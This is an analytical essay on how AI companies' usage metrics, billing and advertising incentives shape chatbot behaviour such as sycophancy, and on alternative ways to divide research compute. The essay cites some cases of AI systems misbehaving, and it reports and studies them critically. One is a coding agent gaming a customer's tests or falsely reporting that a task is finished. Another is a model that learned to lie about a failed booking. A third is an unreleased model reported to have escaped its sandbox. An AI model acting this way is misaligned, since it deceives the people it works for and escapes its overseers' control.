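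Many users were furious about GPT-5, partly because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched. They found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Within days he brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

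OpenAI now looked at usage to decide whether to withdraw a model, as well as whether to launch one. But none of these reports says that usage had fallen when Altman reversed the decision, and the protests alone are enough to explain the reversal.

The people who protested were unrepresentative of ChatGPT's users. In the week after the launch, 27% of the Reddit posts that Dai and colleagues studied expressed anger at the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o or complained of missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional attachment or support, whereas an OpenAI study of ordinary use had found that less than 2% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A company relying on complaints alone would have greatly overestimated how many people wanted a companion, but message counts did not show how much those people valued one.

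### The October goal

In October, Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time about growth. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times.

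This is strong evidence that OpenAI had a usage target and that a senior manager blamed the safer model for a lack of growth, but it doesn't show how teams pursued the target. They could have made ChatGPT warmer, or they could have made it faster or more reliable, as Fidji Simo, the head of products, wanted. Nobody has reported that a team's compute depended on the 5% target.

On 27 October, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec to tell its models to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The company said that month's changes to GPT-5 had made replies that broke its mental health guidelines 65% less frequent.

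A target for daily users gives managers little reason to notice the people those guidelines protect. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 out of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, the number of users would have fallen by 0.07%, barely affecting progress towards a 5% increase.

ChatGPT's growth slowed after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in late April 2025. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, a Korean news report by 문 (2026), gives 800 million for October 2025, 900 million for February 2026 and 1 billion for July. ChatGPT therefore gained more than 50 million users a month until October, then about 25 million a month until February. This slowdown is weak evidence that flattery drove the earlier growth, because Google released a popular image generator in August 2025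 and a strong new model in November, and a product with 800 million users has fewer people left to attract.

### The December "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". The Journal reported that he called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which he said should help it achieve results such as topping LM Arena. He also wanted the chatbot to draw more on what it knew about each person.

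The memo came seven months after OpenAI blamed user feedback for a sycophantic model. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of user feedback and could now benefit from its other effects. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

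Altman called for a training signal, but he also redirected resources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that work on AI agents and advertising would be delayed, and the Journal reported that projects such as Sora would pause for eight weeks. Delaying advertising suggests that OpenAI's immediate priority was popularity more than revenue.

The code red is the episode in ChatGPT's history that comes closest to a usage-based budget. Executives saw rivals gaining users, moved resources to the most popular product, and told its developers to train on users' preferences. If OpenAI did this regularly, usage would influence both who got resources and what they did with them. But this was one emergency decision, and the published reports give no figures for chips and don't show that teams with better usage figures received more than other teams.

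The Journal reported that executives released GPT-5.2 that month over the objections of some employees who wanted more time to improve it. As with HH, managers overruled staff, but the reported motive was to regain momentum, and no A/B result is known to have influenced the decision.

Not all of the later updates are what one would expect from a push for approval. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational. In February, it made the tone "more measured and grounded", and in March it said that GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback about tone and had fewer unnecessary caveats. Fewer caveats could make a model more candid or more careless, depending on which ones it omits. Without sycophancy tests from before and after the code red, we can't tell from these descriptions whether ChatGPT became more flattering.

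### Slower answers and daily users

Usage figures also affected how much ChatGPT reasoned before it replied. GPT-5 launched with a router that automatically sent difficult questions to slower reasoning models. Altman said this raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

OpenAI withdrew the router for free users in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cited a source who said the router had reduced daily active users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. If that is right, judging the router by daily active users penalized replies that might have been more accurate. OpenAI itself cited user feedback, and cost may also have been a reason, since reasoning models use more compute for each question.

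In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long one of its reasoning models thought on the standard and light settings because it had observed that people preferred faster replies. This probably helps someone who wants a quick email draft. Someone who asks whether a contract is safe to sign may also prefer the faster answer, and not find out until much later what it missed.

In both cases, OpenAI used the metric as a launch test to help decide what to offer users, and neither change was related to flattery.

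### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and most had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it. Only paying customers had access, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that about 100,000 users remained, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The Times had put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, and if that was right, several times as many remained.

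OpenAI officials gave a different reason in internal meetings. They said they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Low usage and concern about harm both favoured retirement, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered more to the company. The decision would have been more informative if a fifth of paying customers had still used the model every day.

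To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* attributed both GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional connections with people, often by mirroring and encouraging them. If so, it would be hard to remove the harm without losing some of the appeal.

Some users campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o, and a few tried to build their own copies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on the campaign, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal. Training on approval may therefore make a faulty model harder to withdraw, an effect that no A/B test measures.

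### Return visits and teaser-style endings

OpenAI denies that it tries to keep people talking. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, it said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track how often people return, from one day to the next or over a month, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

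This distinction is reasonable, because a person who gets a clear answer in two minutes and comes back the next day is probably better served than one who spends an hour getting the same answer. Bing's engineers also chose return visits over the number of searches, after finding that worse results made people search more.

HH is the main evidence against relying on daily return, the kind of measure OpenAI defends. According to employees, HH did best on that measure but was too sycophantic to keep. OpenAI withdrew it so quickly that nobody knows whether people would have kept returning. The company has also argued that its interests match its users', since people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe for the long term. But people may also pay for a chatbot because they are attached to it, as some of the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back evidently were.

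By early 2026, ChatGPT often ended its replies with a hook such as "You'll never believe…" or an offer to reveal three more things. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) compared these endings to clickbait designed to prolong the conversation. OpenAI reduced them in an update on 16 March, and in May it said that its next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

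No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI designed the hooks. Training could have produced them by accident if users tended to prefer replies that ended with an offer of more help. No one has reported how removing them affected usage, either. If conversations became shorter and OpenAI accepted the loss, that would support its claim that it doesn't pursue time spent. OpenAI may also have found that the hooks irritated people enough to drive them away, in which case removing them would have helped return rates too.

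GPT-5.5 Instant also drew more on what ChatGPT knew about each user, starting with paying customers on the web. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that such changes could make people rely more on the chatbot. The changes could also make it less candid, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when models had a profile of the user. OpenAI could test this by asking GPT-5.5 Instant the same questions with and without its stored knowledge about the user, and counting how often it agreed with something false.

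## How companies with different metrics compare

If usage metrics change how models behave, companies that track different metrics should sell chatbots whose characters differ accordingly. Elon Musk has reportedly pushed xAI staff to track how many seconds people spend talking to its chatbot, Grok. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for the text its Claude models read and write. The two companies' products differ roughly as the theory predicts, most clearly in the companion characters that xAI instructed to hold people's attention. But the companies also differ in their founders, customers and training methods, and there are too few companies to tell which difference matters.

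### Counting seconds at X and xAI

Musk first promoted the measure at X, the social network he bought in 2022. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total time people spent there, which averaged 360.7 billion seconds a day, or about 100 million hours. He called the measure the "hardest to game", according to *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024). A source at X told Robison that a count of daily or monthly users includes any bot that stays logged in, while a count of seconds excludes bots.

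A total of seconds doesn't show how many people spent them. Someone who spends eight hours on X adds as much as 16 people who spend half an hour each, so a site that was losing its casual users could still report growth. The company can also raise the total with anything that makes people stay longer, though it may be hard to inflate with bots.

After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI trying to make Grok more popular. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cited two people who said he championed the metric "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

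Within weeks of Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The reporters obtained the companions' instructions from the source code of Grok's website. Ani was instructed to be possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", another companion to leave people "breathless and wanting more right now", and a third to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

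This evidence is unusually direct because someone at xAI wrote that a chatbot should keep people talking. It also shows that a company can change a chatbot's character without a reward signal or an A/B test. A paragraph of instructions uses almost no research compute, so xAI could have made Ani clingy however it divided its compute among research teams. But the instructions applied to the companions, so they aren't evidence of how Grok behaves on other tasks, such as checking a contract.

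### Looser limits and a small safety team

xAI also relaxed its rules on sexual material. It had originally told several teams to skip such content when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, and one employee said the team working on speech regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. For most of that year xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI.

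Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One employee said they had often seen users ask Grok to undress people since spring 2025, and that it usually complied. In December xAI built its image editor into X, which let such pictures spread much faster and more widely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. xAI later restricted the feature and advertised for more safety staff.

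The metric may not have caused any of this. xAI asked staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual material several weeks before Musk formally left the government, and Siddiqui and colleagues say his push to increase user active seconds came after he left. The order of events is uncertain because he was already a visible presence at xAI that spring. A general wish for more users could explain both the waiver and the metric. No published document links a particular product decision to the metric.

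Musk's taste is another possible explanation. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with him, said he often messaged xAI's engineers to ask for a more "based" Grok, meaning roughly one less concerned with causing offence. Her custody dispute with him could bias her account, but xAI had promoted Grok as edgy and occasionally vulgar from the start.

### Whether the changes brought users

Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to data from the research firm Apptopia reported in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The share had reached 12.0% in December, so about three quarters of the gain came before downloads surged in January, when the undressing scandal was in the news. The companions were available for much of that earlier period, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of better models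 or promotion on X.

A growth target can change a model's character without producing growth. The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT* cited a New York Times report that Musk had earlier tried to make Grok "edgier" in the hope of driving growth on X. Grok then produced antisemitic and racist replies, and several senior researchers left.

xAI may also have chosen to count time because it had little revenue to count. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, reported from a share-offering document that Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, while only about 1.9 million people paid for a premium subscription. A company in that position learns more from minutes of use than from sales.

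The same problem affects comparisons with companion apps. Chai Research chose its chatbot's replies partly by whether they kept people talking, but it was already selling companionship when it adopted that metric, so the product could have determined the metric rather than the reverse.

### What Anthropic's customers pay for

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from metered use of its models and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. An analyst told Morningstar that Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software, was the biggest source of growth.

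A revenue metric weights customers very differently from a count of users. Just over 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, or about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at about $230 each. By revenue, an average large customer counts for as much as about 9,500 small ones. Anthropic has little financial reason to flatter a person on a $20 plan who asks about his marriage, but it also has little financial reason to notice if Claude gives him bad advice.

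Anthropic also reports net revenue retention, which compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put it at about 900%, meaning those customers were paying nine times as much. If a customer stays but halves their use, net revenue retention falls, while ordinary retention does not. Anthropic can therefore raise net revenue retention by getting existing customers to use Claude more, which can mean giving them better results or just billing them for more text.

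Businesses mostly pay an agent to finish a task, and praising the customer doesn't help it do that. They can sometimes check whether the task is finished, but they can only reward success they can see, so a model could learn to look successful. A coding agent asked to fix a calculation might, for example, write a program that returns the right answers for the customer's tests and wrong ones for everything else. It might also report that it has finished when one step has failed. This problem can also arise at companies that sell to consumers. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to lie about a failed booking after simulated consumers rewarded the lie.

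Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering document that its models might fabricate outputs or conceal information (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Lawyers include many possibilities in such lists of risks, so the lists don't show how often Claude does these things or whether selling to businesses makes them more common.

The revenue goal can also conflict with enforcing the rules. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The company would lose much of that revenue if it removed those customers.

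### Billing by the token

Anthropic charges $20 for every million tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 writes. If a business requests a million reports a month and each takes 1,000 tokens, it pays $20,000 a month for the output. If the model writes 4,000 tokens for each report, the bill is $80,000, even if the extra text is padding. When an agent succeeds on its third attempt, the customer can also pay for the two failed attempts.

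However, a company's finance department sees these bills every month, whereas few people add up the hours they spend with a free chatbot. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and executives warned that companies could switch to cheaper models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

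Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. This counts against the idea that the company simply makes its models write more to earn more. But cost per task depends on the price of tokens as well as the number used, so a 40% cut in token price would produce the same saving even if responses were just as long. Figures for tokens per task would show whether Opus 5.5 had become more concise.

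Subscriptions create the opposite incentive. A subscriber pays the same flat monthly fee whether answers are short or long, so unnecessary text uses Anthropic's chip time without bringing in revenue. Since the same models serve both groups, Anthropic has a financial reason to make them wordier for some customers and more concise for others.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a billing change that could help test this. Until May 2026, many businesses paid a fixed fee of $40 or $200 a month for each user. Anthropic then began billing them separately for tokens, because agents and automated scripts were using far more than people did. Extra text for those customers, which had been a cost to Anthropic, became a source of revenue. If later models wrote longer answers to the same questions, the billing change would be a plausible cause,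 though customers would also have a new reason to complain about length.

Businesses may also react fairly quickly to a model they dislike. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slowdown partly to complaints about three successive Opus models and to a strong rival from OpenAI, but he also mentioned data-retention problems and seasonal effects. If the complaints mattered, faults that customers notice can reduce revenue growth within months. A hidden error in a program that nobody runs until the following year would not affect revenue that soon.

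### Advertising in chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to show ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that each brand in the first test would commit at least $200,000. Microsoft's Copilot already carried ads.

Anthropic replied in February that Claude would carry no ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a person who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one that carried ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The person might not be able to tell whether that reason had shaped the advice.

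OpenAI's promise answers that objection if the company keeps it. But Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". If a chatbot shows an ad after every fifth reply, a ten-reply conversation earns twice as much as a five-reply one, even if advertisers have no influence on the replies. OpenAI, by contrast, treats people returning often as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

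Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument and based a Super Bowl campaign on it. It gave no evidence that ads had changed any chatbot's behaviour. It admitted that the choice involved trade-offs and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

A company that gives up ads still has other reasons to want people to come back. The table compares what a company gains from longer answers and more frequent visits under each way of charging.

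| How the customer pays | A longer answer | Another visit |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | Adds revenue | Adds revenue |
| Flat subscription | Adds cost | Adds cost, but makes the customer less likely to cancel |
| Free, with ads | Adds cost, unless it makes room for another ad | Gives another chance to show ads |

All three give a company some reason to encourage return visits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising product in Anthropic's share-offering document, so Anthropic lacks the incentive in the last row but still has the other two.

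Comparing the free and paid versions of ChatGPT would not settle whether ads affect its character. If both run on the same model, any change OpenAI made to the model to increase ad revenue would also affect subscribers who see no ads.

### Sycophancy scores beside the metrics

Tests that put the same questions to several companies' models allow a more direct comparison, but the results are mixed. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, giving the model a profile of the user barely changed how often Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately, but raised the rate by about 21 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. This is consistent with selling to businesses producing less flattery than competing for daily users. But GPT-4o Mini is a small model from an older generation, and its size or age could easily explain the gap.

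The newer models that Isley and colleagues tested had much closer scores. Google runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, while Anthropic sells no ads. Yet neither Gemini 3.7 Flash nor Claude Sonnet 5 favoured the person telling the story, and their scores were 0.02 apart. Telling either model to be more receptive changed its score by more than 0.02.

Models from one company can also differ a lot. OpenAI released both the effusive GPT-4o and the cooler GPT-5 while it was closely tracking daily users. One model from each company is therefore a poor sample of what that company's metric produces, especially if one model is large and recent and the other is smaller and older.

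### Why a handful of companies can't settle the cause

Suppose researchers ranked three companies by how strongly they expected each company's metrics to reward flattery, then tested a model from each. Three companies can be ranked in six orders, so the predicted order would appear by luck one time in six. Even a perfect match would therefore miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is one in twenty. Testing ten models from each company would measure each company's average more precisely, but with only three companies, the chance of a lucky match would still be one in six.

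A larger sample would not remove the other differences between the companies. Musk took his preference for seconds as a metric from X to xAI, so the metric's effects are hard to separate from his own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty might make its models more candid than its revenue metric would, or it might make no difference.

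The companies' users also differ, but a mostly male audience doesn't by itself explain xAI's companions. Kantrowitz reported that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, compared with 49.9% of ChatGPT's, and suggested that xAI had built features such as Ani to attract men. Men also made up 77.8% of Claude's users, though, and Anthropic has built nothing like Ani. Grok's users may still want different things from a chatbot than Claude's do.

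Like xAI, OpenAI saw a market for sexual content. In February 2026 it was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT, although some of its staff opposed the idea. OpenAI said at the time that it did not optimise for time spent, so either its other usage goals led it to the same product, or both companies were responding to demand that any consumer chatbot would face.

Changes within a company are more informative than differences between companies, because the founders and most of the staff usually stay the same. Anthropic changed how it billed businesses in May 2026, OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT that year and made revenue its main measure in December, and xAI began using user active seconds as a metric in 2025. If each change had an even chance of preceding a shift in the predicted direction, all four would do so by luck one time in 16. Researchers would have to write down their predictions before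 testing the models, since almost any change in a chatbot's manner can be made to fit a metric afterwards.

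## Other ways to divide compute and judge models

An AI company can stop using usage metrics to divide compute but still use them to judge models, or the reverse. A different budget rule changes which projects exist, while new measures and vetoes change what training rewards or which versions the company releases. Most of the evidence on budget rules comes from Google's data centres and science funding.

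### Reserved shares

The simplest alternative, since it changes only the budget, is to set aside a fixed share of research compute for work that nobody expects to raise usage. The best-known attempt in AI is the 20% share that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered. Such a promise would be easier to enforce if the company defined it as a percentage of each quarter's research compute and handed over the chips in advance, so the team didn't have to keep applying for them.

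Managers may object that reserved chips will sit idle. *The Internal Capacity Market*, a tianpan.co guide for companies whose teams share access to AI models, describes a common solution. Each type of work gets a guaranteed minimum, and other teams can borrow any unused part of it until it is needed back. The guide gives practical advice and no measured results, but this method would leave far fewer reserved chips idle.

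Relabelling is harder to prevent. If a company reserves chips for research on users' well-being, a team that wants to raise retention has a reason to call its project well-being research. Somebody then has to judge which projects qualify, and teams will lobby that person.

### Training runs that wait for safety evidence

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own use of compute because of safety concerns, not usage. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. There were also early signs that the Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned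 run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

Many experiments had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It also began monitoring more of its models' activity. It estimated that this would take extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a kind of budget rule, since a team without the evidence couldn't use the chips. But OpenAI would be judging its own documents, and the risks it had in mind were cyberattacks and deception, so a model that flattered people could pass.

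A company that slows down alone may also lose customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares.

### Google's internal auction

A company can also let its teams buy compute from each other. Google tried this with ordinary computing resources, as Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) describe in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*. Engineering teams used an internal currency they were given to bid for bundles of processors, memory and disk space in particular data centres, and they could sell what they didn't need.

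Google set prices with a clock auction, in which the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. Suppose 100 chips are for sale and three teams each submit an all-or-nothing bid:

| Team | Chips wanted | Most it will pay | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 300 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 120 | 3 |

At a price of 1 the teams want 140 chips, so the price goes up. Just above 3, team C drops out and the other two want exactly 100. The auction ends, and A and B both pay that price per chip, although they would have paid more.

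Google also set higher starting prices in crowded data centres to encourage teams to leave them. In six auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders, many teams moved to emptier ones. Others paid large premiums to stay, presumably because moving their software would have cost them more. Central planners would have struggled to tell these two groups apart.

The teams learned quickly, and over the last three auctions the median gap between a winning team's bid and the price it paid fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. Some teams also learned to profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates of need.

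These auctions mostly settled where teams would run their work. Somebody still had to judge whose work mattered and decide how much currency each team received. An AI company that handed out currency in proportion to revenue would in effect still be allocating compute by usage. If every team received the same amount, teams with popular products would lose their advantage, and a team doing long-term research could save up for one big experiment.

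Other attempts have had trouble keeping their users. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* covers two auction systems for shared research computers, including PlanetLab, a network used by many universities. Some researchers couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. The designers also taxed savings. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed that projects of this kind recur every few years without catching on.

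### Priority bands

Google's Borg system, which assigns jobs to machines, relies more on ranks than on prices. According to tianpan.co, every job belongs to one of four bands: monitoring, production, batch or best-effort. When machines run short, a production job can push out a batch job but not another production job, since that could set off a chain of evictions.

Bands like these would keep a chatbot running during a busy afternoon. But if an AI company put user traffic in the production band and experiments in the batch band, research would lose chips whenever the product became more popular. The scheduling software would apply this priority automatically, without anyone having to decide that popularity mattered more. A guaranteed minimum for research would limit this loss. Teams would still argue over which band they belonged in, and tianpan.co recommends charging more for urgent work,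 since otherwise every team will call its work urgent.

### Expert review

Public supercomputers have also long had more requests than they can meet. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the time on some of the country's most powerful computers. Panels of scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and a separate review checks whether the software is ready for such a large machine. An AI company could do the same with outside reviewers, although it would have to show them its research plans. OpenAI's research heads already rank projects, so outside review would mainly reduce the influence of internal politics.

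Expert reviewers can be too cautious, however. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project, which won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and reports some broader evidence of the same caution. Scientists who had won generous long-term funding elsewhere went on to write more of the most cited papers in their fields, yet NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores. The scientists may also have put less work into those applications because they needed the money less.

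Reviewers who know a field well tend to know the people in it too, which invites lobbying. A panel also can't easily judge whether people will want the result, and usage data would help with that.

### Long grants that tolerate early failure

The long-term funding in that study came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that supports people instead of projects. It appoints investigators for about five years and usually renews them at least once. If it ends their appointment, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money. At renewal, investigators submit only their five best papers. A standard NIH grant runs for three to five years, pays for a specific project, and is harder to renew after a failure.

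Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, then weighted the rest so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments.

| Papers after appointment | HHMI scientists compared with the others |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
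| Among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Cited less than the scientist's own previous worst | +35% |

The HHMI scientists had more big successes and more flops, as one would expect of people taking greater risks. The timing of their results matters even more for an AI company. The two groups' output was about the same for three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who checked after three years would have concluded that the programme didn't work.

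Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." Researchers would find it hard to keep believing that at a company that reassessed budgets every quarter, or that told staff to aim for results in about six months, as OpenAI's December memo did.

HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its reviewers may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something original. It also gave its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did, so patience alone may not explain the results. AI experiments finish faster than experiments on mice, so a grant of one or two years might be long enough, though nobody has tested this with compute.

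### Partial lotteries

Some science funders first reject the weak proposals, then draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this for its small Explorer Grants since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't decide between proposals near the cut-off.

The argument for a lottery is that experts are better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. In an experiment published in 2018, Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. All 25 had already won funding, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals, which is the case where a lottery makes sense.

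With a lottery, teams would have little reason to lobby once their proposals had passed the first stage. A lottery would also produce evidence missing from the debate about usage and budgets. If 40 proposals passed and the company had chips for 20, comparing the winners with the losers would show what effect the extra compute had, including on the models the teams built.

Lotteries suit small experiments, but no sensible company would use one to decide on a training run that takes up half its chips. The company would also need to limit entries, because teams could improve their odds by splitting one project into five.

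### A laboratory with 10,000 chips

The drawbacks of these rules are easier to see in an invented case. A laboratory has 10,000 research chips and five teams that start with 2,000 each. Last quarter, the teams' work brought in 50,000, 30,000, 15,000, 5,000 and 0 new daily users. Under a pure usage rule, the laboratory divides all the chips in proportion to those gains.

A mixed rule allocates 4,000 units of compute according to usage, gives each team 600 regardless of usage, awards 2,000 as two-year grants after expert review, and assigns four blocks of 250 by lottery.

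| Team | Pure usage rule | Mixed: usage | Mixed: minimum | Mixed: grants | Mixed: lottery | Mixed: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat style | 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 0 | 250 | 2,850 |
| Speed | 3,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Coding | 1,500 | 600 | 600 | 200 | 500 | 1,900 |
| Accuracy | 500 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 250 | 1,850 |
| Long-term research | 0 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,600 |

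If each team's gain in users grows with the square root of its chips, the pure rule brings in about 131,000 daily users in the next quarter and the mixed rule about 108,000, or 18% fewer. The mixed rule also takes people's time for reviews, which this comparison doesn't count.

The pure rule's harms don't appear in the same quarter. The long-term team closes, and the accuracy team can no longer run an experiment that needs 1,500 chips.

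The mixed rule gives up about 95,000 users over a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the protected teams might find. If the extra chips give those teams a one in ten chance each year of a discovery the company would otherwise miss, the discovery has to be worth about 950,000 users, or nearly two years of growth under the pure rule. If the chance is one in three, it has to be worth about 285,000. Executives who disagree about reserved research may be disagreeing about those odds. The calculation leaves out any harm that more accurate models would prevent without attracting users.

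Protecting teams from usage figures can also protect weak work. If the long-term team produced nothing for two years, it would have used 16% of the laboratory's research chips in that time, and its leaders could always say that the breakthrough was close. Kohavi and colleagues found at Microsoft that a lot of well-meant work fails.

HHMI dealt with this by being lenient only at the first review, when it let 15.5% of its investigators go. At the second, it let go 28.3% of those who remained. The scientists' achievements made little difference at the first review and a large difference at the second. An AI company could copy this by judging a protected team on its research results after two years, with a real chance of closure. Allocating compute by usage also protects weak work when a team gets credit for growth that a popular product would have had anyway.

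Even the mixed rule gives the chat style team the most chips, and it doesn't stop that team from training on thumbs-up ratings. A company that wants candid models will therefore have to change its measures and launch rules as well.

### Guardrails and long-run control groups

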